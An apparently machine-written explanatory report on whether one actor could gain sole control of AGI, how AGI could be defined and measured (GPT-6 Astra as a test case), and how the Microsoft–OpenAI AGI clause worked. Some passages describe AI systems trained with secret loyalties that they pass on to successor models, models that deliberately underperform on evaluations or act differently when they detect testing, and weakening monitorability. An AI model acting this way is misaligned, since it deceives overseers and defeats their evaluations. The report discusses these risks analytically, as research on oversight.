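# Whether one actor can be kept from sole control of artificial general intelligence, and how anyone would know

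## What does it mean for one actor to control AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though researchers and companies dispute the exact definition. Many people, including some who run AI companies, fear that one company, government or small group could be the only one to have the first AGI and could then gain power over everyone else. People in this debate also often refer to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

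A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer sets these numbers by training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text, code and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model's outputs are good. The developer can then run the model, which means using the finished weights to compute an answer to a request. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training is the big upfront expense. Once it is over, the same chips can run many copies of the model at once, so whoever holds the weights of an AGI and enough chips has something closer to a workforce than to a single clever machine.

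Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones are Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Some keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models.

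### Who controls, and what

The "one actor" could be a company, a state, or a small group inside either. The small group is easy to overlook. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes the number of people who work on an AI project from the number who control it. A laboratory with thousands of staff may answer to one chief executive, and a national project to one official.

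"Control" is looser still, because people use it for several different things. It can mean owning the system (holding the weights and the chips), deciding who may use it, or being able to stop others from building their own. In practice, an actor often has one of these without the others. According to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model it had built, on 27 July 2026. From that day the company had little say over who ran it. The United States government does not own American companies' frontier models, but its export controls limit who can buy the most advanced chips, which gives it some power to hold back other builders.

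A company can also sell a model to millions of people while keeping a better one for its own use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar noted in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that developers already used models internally months before releasing them. A few months hardly matter when progress is slow, but if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, the internal model could become far more capable than the public one in that time.

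Wide use of AI is poor evidence that many actors control it, because a model's owner decides which version customers can rent and for how long.

In this report, one actor has sole control of AGI if it decides who may use the most capable AI and no one else has anything comparable. A developer whose best model is three weeks ahead of a rival's does not have sole control, because the rival's model can do nearly all the same work. Sole control therefore depends on the size of the lead, measured as the number of months the second developer needs to match what the first has now. The definition does not require the actor to be able to stop others from building comparable AI, though that ability strongly affects how long sole control would last.

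### From Bostrom's singleton to Altman's warnings

Much of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allotment of territory. The concept is deliberately broad, covering a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that everyone had adopted and enforced on everyone else.

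Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he did not regard this as bad in itself. A good one could end arms races and other contests that separate powers cannot, but he worried about a bad one. When a single state goes wrong, its competitors may overtake it, its people may leave, and its neighbours offer an example to copy or sometimes invade it. A singleton would have no competitors or neighbours, its people would have nowhere else to go, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely.

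Bostrom wrote that one route to a singleton was a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, which its holder could use to keep everyone else from catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", which Grace defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A government or company could have this advantage without ever using it to take over and form a singleton. Readers of Grace's guide argued about whether the United States had such an advantage while it alone had the atomic bomb. One thought that it may have, and that it fortunately held back. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that the destruction of a few cities would not have defeated it.

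Sole control of AGI is a weaker condition than either of Bostrom's. A company might be the only one with an AGI for six months and use it only to sell accounting services. Whether it could then dominate anyone is a separate question, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for the same guide, doubted it. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and because it earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. That figure depends heavily on the budget. In the same proportions, a developer that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase, which is still enormous but much less far-fetched.

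Fear of sole control also helped create OpenAI, one of the companies that people now fear. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message. That December they and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. Its founding announcement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day, includes the word "safely" in that sentence, but the text on OpenAI's own site does not. Much of the later quarrel is about that qualifier, because the more widely a dangerous technology spreads, the more people can misuse it.

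By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. In September two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that his terms opened a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which they and Musk both feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create, so it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk create one. They also had doubts about Altman, and told him that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk said that he would have control at first, but that this would "change quickly", and that he would hold about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. These emails come from OpenAI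 (2024), which chose and published them while Musk was suing it, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the same struggle from emails revealed in the court case.

In another email from the collection, sent in July 2017, ten weeks before the warning about dictatorship, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". This isn't necessarily hypocritical. If you believe that somebody will get to AGI first, and you trust yourself more than the others, trying to get far ahead looks responsible, but every competitor can reason the same way.

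OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed the company to avoid uses of it that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. That promise was meant to prevent a reckless race, but it is an odd way to prevent concentration of power, because keeping it would leave the world with one fewer strong project.

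In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a small handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and he pledged OpenAI to the latter. He did not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing, and wrote only that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he had omitted the option of a variety of competing providers. Altman was offering everyone access to AGI, but OpenAI could still decide who gets how much of it.

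In August Altman told an interviewer that people who fear AI escaping human control feel a need to protect the world and become willing to trade liberty for safety, which could itself concentrate control in a few hands. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants more government regulation, and pointed out that OpenAI's own most powerful models remain closed. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reports that on 14 September Altman named losing control of AI and a dangerous concentration of power as two ways AI progress could go very badly. These risks are in tension because locking up the most capable models guards against accidents and misuse but also leaves fewer people in control of them.

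### How control of AI could become political power

A company with a very good model still has no police, no army and no right to tax. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of how such a company, or a head of state, might use AI to seize power. Their account concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which goes beyond the working definition of AGI. They expect AI to reach this level soon after AGI, because AI able to do AI research could speed up its own improvement. Three things then make a coup easier.

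One is an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but AI systems that replace them might obey orders that people would refuse. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. For example, an army might rush to buy autonomous robots during a crisis, and the robots might be trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not trained on which comes first when the two conflict. In a conflict, they might simply obey the head of state. The authors acknowledge that there will also be pressure to build systems that put the law first, especially in armies and governments.

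An AI system could also be built with a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group. In the paper's main example, the chief executive of an AI company replaces engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on. Years later the army buys systems descended from this line, tests them, finds nothing wrong and deploys them. The chief executive then orders them to act for him. According to the paper, developers in April 2025 could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and building it into a prominent model would have taken substantial technical work that colleagues would notice. The paper warns that this check would disappear if AI systems replaced those colleagues.

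The last factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. People could keep one another in check if everybody had the same AI, but developers will probably withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public, for good reasons, and perhaps from most of their own employees. A chief executive or a president can insist on an exemption, so a handful of people might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. This factor is the most closely tied to sole control because it is the only one that does not depend on governments or armies already using AI. It also strengthens the other two, since auditors with weaker AI than the company they are auditing may be unable to find a hidden loyalty in the company's AI.

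All this rests on argument and invented scenarios, and it assumes AI far more advanced than any that existed when the paper was written. The paper also doesn't claim that competition would remove the danger. It considers the risk significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so even someone who seized one government would be far from total control. It lists several things that might keep power spread out, including commercial competition that gives customers access to ever better models, and a burst of AI self-improvement that stalls and lets the laggards catch up.

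Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in 2026 and writes there in his own name, fears a similar outcome even without a coup. In the launch post of the company's *AI Futures* blog, Ball (2026) starts from David Hume's observation that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Political power has always depended on soldiers, police and officials willing to serve, and on taxpayers willing to pay. Autonomous systems could do the work of the soldiers, police and officials, and a state could draw its revenue from the output of data centres instead of from wages. The people would then have little left to bargain with. Ball thinks they could lose their power even if they kept voting, because rights on paper ("parchment barriers", in James Madison's phrase) are weak when nobody has the strength to insist on them.

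If Ball is right, preventing sole control would not be enough. Five states could each have an AGI and an automated army, so that none had sole control, and each could still stop needing its citizens. Rivalry between states does preserve outsiders who could resist, shelter refugees or offer a better example, safeguards that would be missing under Bostrom's bad singleton. Ball also thinks that a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions would be just as badly balanced. He wants a balance in which no single actor or small set of actors can dominate the rest.

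### Prevention and detection

This raises two practical questions. Can anyone prevent one actor from gaining sole control of AGI? And if prevention failed, would others find out in time to do something about it?

Answering either question requires some test for AGI. A law, a treaty or a company's promise has to take effect at a definite point. If it takes effect too early, it restricts ordinary software and governments will not maintain it for long, but if it takes effect too late, the leading actor may be impossible to restrain. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had this problem. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for its promise to stop competing, so somebody would have to decide how close another company's unfinished system was to AGI.

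Detection has the same need, because a data centre full of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is running an AGI or a popular chatbot. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore have to know what they are looking for. They also have to expect concealment, so a usable test would have to work even when the system's owner wants the test to fail. Davidson and his co-authors observed in April 2025 that no rule obliged developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on its evaluations if its master told it to.

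## How would anyone know that an AI system is AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that people would probably date AGI to about this time and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

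Huang had announced AGI once before, in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). His standard was modest, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He also has an interest in the answer, since Astra trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want a test that doesn't depend on his word.

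### Five definitions and their tests

The best-known definition is the economic one in OpenAI's Charter, which compares autonomous AI with people at most kinds of valuable work. To test this properly, someone would have to list the jobs in an economy, weight them by value, and give the same tasks to people and to an unsupervised AI. The Charter does not specify whether physical work counts or which humans the AI must beat. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and it is hard to see what test would follow from that.

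In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer. It rates a system separately on how well it performs, in percentiles of skilled adults, and on how many kinds of task it can handle. "Competent AGI" would match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The chatbots of the time were one level lower, at "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the Competent level is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The scale gave researchers a vocabulary, but Morris and her colleagues left the choice of tasks to others.

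*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical analysis of human ability tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

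The battery lists tasks rather than fixed questions. A grader might check whether a model can recall a story after a delay, find a path through a maze or judge which of two notes is higher. For each task, the grader can use whatever tests are best at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four out of ten for vision, and zero for storing long-term memories. It could not keep learning from experience, so users had to supply the context again each time. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that weighting all abilities equally hides how serious this gap is. An AI with no lasting memory but perfect scores on everything else would get 90, even though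 it could not learn a colleague's name. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

The computer scientist François Chollet thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a system can perform well on anything it has practised enough. ARC Prize, which runs his ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Its tests therefore consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge.

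The most demanding of the five comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) in 2047. Both groups answered in April and May 2026, before Astra.

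These definitions measure different things, so more evidence about AI will not necessarily make them agree. Aguilera Briones illustrates this by testing the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the graded levels, the cognitive battery and the learning-efficiency definition, and was undecided under the economic definition because there was too little data on AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and scored the claim, so the result is an illustration, not an independent finding.

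### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

Much of the argument about Astra concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, so the test measures how much trial and error a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds.

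When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent. By late July, another model had reached 30%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both of them records. The gap between them came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and carries information from one turn to the next.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

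The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. Many news outlets compared this with the 7.8% scored by the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous.

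Which score counts depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its software. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But the people who took the test could remember their reasoning between moves, so letting a model do the same isn't obviously unfair. The higher score seems more relevant to the danger of sole control, because anyone who used AI to gain power would give it every tool available. The lower score is better for judging how far one developer is ahead of another.

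ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the organisation had warned when the test came out that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made a similar objection on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had argued for years that AI should. But nobody knew how robust that ability was, and he expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check. In February, he and two colleagues had argued more generally in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, are not the flexibility that people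 have historically meant by general intelligence.

Marcus replied to Huang's post by complaining of "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he judged that Astra fell short of conventional definitions despite its progress in areas such as programming. Marcus has his own criteria: he co-wrote the cognitive battery, and he has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten difficult tasks. An AI would have to complete eight of them to give strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet completed any.

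Forrester, a consultancy, replies that several of those ten tasks would require superintelligence, and that sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI. It published its own criteria in August 2025 and thinks Astra now meets the lowest stage. Setting the criteria in advance counts in Forrester's favour, but that stage requires only that AI work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence.

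There is less evidence about ordinary work. Business Standard gives Astra's scores as 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. None of these figures shows how a human worker would have done. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from real workplace tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below the place its predecessor had held.

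| Definition | What a system must do | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Undecided: no broad comparison with human workers |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks ("Competent AGI") | Undecided: far above the median in some fields, unproven in others |
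| Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | Score 100 across ten cognitive abilities | Probably fails: little sign of lasting memory |
| ARC Prize's definition | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Undecided: excels at ARC-AGI-3, which covers only part of this |
| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Fails on present evidence |
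| Forrester's first stage | Learn, collaborate and build tools within a domain, under supervision | Meets it, in Forrester's own judgement |

The entry on memory is an inference, because Hendrycks and his co-authors published their scores eleven months before Astra came out. It is based on Forrester's note that what Astra learned in the ARC games disappeared at the end of each run.

### Why measurement gets harder near the threshold

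A calculator is not AGI, because it is superhuman only at arithmetic. Astra is harder to classify because it is excellent at many things and poor at some that people find easy. In the spring, Brockman said that AGI would arrive within a couple of years but would still be "jagged" in this way, according to R&D World. Averaging scores across abilities hides this unevenness, but requiring every ability to reach human level lets one weakness outweigh everything else. Software can also cover up a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and their main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in its working memory because it cannot store anything permanently. They expect this to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If somebody finds a workaround that doesn't fail, it's not clear why the missing ability should still matter.

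Tests also saturate, meaning the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to saturated in about six months, at least with the adapter. A saturated test shows only that AI has passed the highest level the test measures, so researchers build a harder one, and critics accuse them of moving the goalposts.

Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Live Science reported that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the final version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed this and other changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small adjustments until the score peaks. ARC Prize's results suggest that this change was fairly innocent. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting,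 so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of six runs. A difference of 1.3 points hardly matters here, but it could matter near a legal or contractual threshold.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Such a model might behave more carefully during tests than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly if its training had given it a reason to hide its abilities. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but Marcus notes that Astra appears to be less "monitorable" than earlier systems, so this check may be getting weaker.

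Longer tasks are an obvious remedy for saturation, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has gone furthest in using them. It estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tracker of these results, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can't locate the 50% point without enough tasks that the model fails. Extending the scale to a month would mean finding month-long tasks and, ideally, paying people to spend a month on each.

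Even a perfect measurement would not settle how reliable a system must be to count as AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the same Mythos model had a horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. That was already within the range the Institute's experts had predicted for the end of 2026, which is some reason to treat their much later dates for AGI with caution. But the test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Wiblin (2026), reviewing the year's evidence on AGI forecasts, lists the gap between clean tests and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions. The experiments that try to measure this gap are still rather odd. They include a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

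### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the search for a threshold is misguided. They think no level of AI capability will have the immediate, unmistakable effects of a nuclear explosion. A system's abilities in a laboratory don't determine its effect on the world, because businesses have to redesign their work around a new technology, regulators have to permit its use and people have to learn to trust it, all of which can take decades. They also distinguish capability from power, since a very capable system can do little harm if nobody gives it access to anything important. They think people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, if at all. OpenAI seems to rely on the term less than it did. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman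 published in April are less about a future AGI, and more about the present, than the Charter.

The argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but weaker about a single developer. A company that uses AI to do its own AI research controls the computers, the work and the permissions, and doesn't need to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. The delay between capability and effect could therefore be much shorter.

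A distinction can still be useful when its boundary is blurred. People can tell noon from midnight even though there is no exact moment at which dusk becomes night. GPT-4, with 27 points, was below nearly any serious threshold for AGI, while a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would be above nearly all of them. Astra is somewhere in between, and reasonable people can disagree about whether it is AGI without the word losing its meaning.

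The length of the period in which people disagree about whether AI systems count as AGI still matters for the question of sole control. Suppose that this period lasts three years and that the leading developer is six months ahead. Several developers will then have disputed systems at the same time, and there will be no agreed answer about who built AGI first. It would make more sense to ask whether one developer has something that the others cannot match, because that comparison needs no exact definition of AGI.

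### General ability spread over many systems

All five definitions apply to a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that no single system will qualify and that general ability will arise from many narrower AI agents working together, which it calls "patchwork AGI".

Researchers at Google DeepMind give the example of a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent takes the request and passes parts of it to others. A second finds market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from them, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone. The researchers expect cost to encourage such arrangements, because a single model that does everything is too expensive for most tasks. Common standards for how agents find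 and communicate with one another would make these arrangements easier to build.

If so, AGI might arrive without anybody launching it. Skills could accumulate gradually across the network, or a better program for dividing up the work could suddenly make existing agents much more capable together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise this immediately. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. Both methods would require seeing traffic between many companies, which probably no outsider can do at present.

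The idea is still a hypothesis. One weakness is that connecting agents that can't learn permanently from experience may not give the group that ability, though people or ordinary databases might fill some of the gaps. Something like a small patchwork already exists inside companies. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model generated the proof, which still needed independent scrutiny, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. A test of Astra alone would not have shown what OpenAI could do with both models.

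If hundreds of firms own the agents in a patchwork AGI, there may be no sole controller. But if most of the agents are copies of one company's model, or depend on one company's program to assign the work, that company could have far more control than one would expect from the number of firms.

### Declaring AGI too early or too late

Declaring AGI too early causes immediate problems. The declaration can move share prices and set off regulation, as Aguilera Briones points out, and contracts such as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft have attached commercial rights to it. Marcus warned in a lecture in October 2025 that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close, according to R&D World. If governments imposed emergency controls on a system that turned out not to be AGI, they would probably find it harder to get support the next time. A premature declaration could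 also persuade a serious competitor to stop competing if it had made a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter, leaving the supposed winner with less opposition.

A late declaration of AGI gives the leading developer time to use its advantage while everyone else argues about tests. A demanding definition makes a late declaration more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, covers only commercially available AI, so a system that a company kept to itself would never qualify, however capable it became. That restriction is reasonable in a survey about the economy, but it would be a serious flaw in a definition meant to warn people that AGI had arrived.

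AI may develop dangerous abilities before it becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can mount sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI that can do all AI research without people. OpenAI has already classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, Business Standard reports, though people still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

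Declaring too late that a system is AGI may be an irreversible mistake if the developer has meanwhile used the system to get further ahead. People can withdraw a premature declaration, although they lose some money and credibility. This difference is a reason to act before everyone agrees, but each false alarm makes it easier to dismiss the next warning, even if that warning is correct.

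## What can a law or contract measure in place of AGI?

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the test for AGI several times, then apparently dropped it. No other contract has come as close to testing AGI as a legal trigger in practice.

### The clause in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said it needed money for computing power but did not want to build a product, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) quoted Greg Brockman as saying OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The deal therefore used AGI to limit what Microsoft was buying, since Microsoft could help pay for AGI without getting the right to sell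 it.

By November 2023 OpenAI had said that the six directors of its non-profit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that such a system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences, VentureBeat reported. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual to leave such a question to a board, though he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI took its non-profit mission seriously, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with it. The arrangement also relied on the board's membership staying much the same. Later that month the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned, and only one of the six directors kept a seat.

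In private, the companies had apparently agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about documents OpenAI gave its investors. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. It also relayed a source's claim that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, OpenAI's public statements about its licences were at best incomplete.

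Profit can be audited, but it is a poor sign of AGI. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024 without an AGI, while a company that built one and used it only for its own research might earn nothing from it directly. The reported wording also made the test much harder to audit, because it referred to the profits a system was able to make, which somebody would have to forecast.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right of its cloud business, Azure, to host the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which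 would otherwise last until 2030. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use among these methods. Microsoft would keep its rights to other models and to products through 2032, with or without AGI.

An early declaration of AGI would mostly have benefited OpenAI. It could have sold its models through rival clouds and kept more of its revenue, 20% of which went to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Nolan (2025) says in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft had reportedly worried about a premature declaration while OpenAI alone could make one. He considers the panel a win for Microsoft.

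A late declaration of AGI suited Microsoft in some ways but not others. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would gain from anything that made OpenAI more valuable. The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI independently, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any model Microsoft built for that purpose with OpenAI's technology would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said only that the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. So even in a contract about AGI, the companies used a measure of computation to limit what Microsoft could build.

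The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that nobody had published the panel's criteria or named its members. Both chief executives had also been dismissive of the idea they now relied on. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had described claiming an AGI milestone for oneself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

Under the published terms, the panel could rule only on a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This protected Microsoft from a false claim of AGI, but the panel would have had no role if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. That gap hardly mattered in this contract, because a declaration would have saved OpenAI money. But a law that imposed burdens on whoever had AGI would give the developer, the party that knew most, a reason not to declare it.

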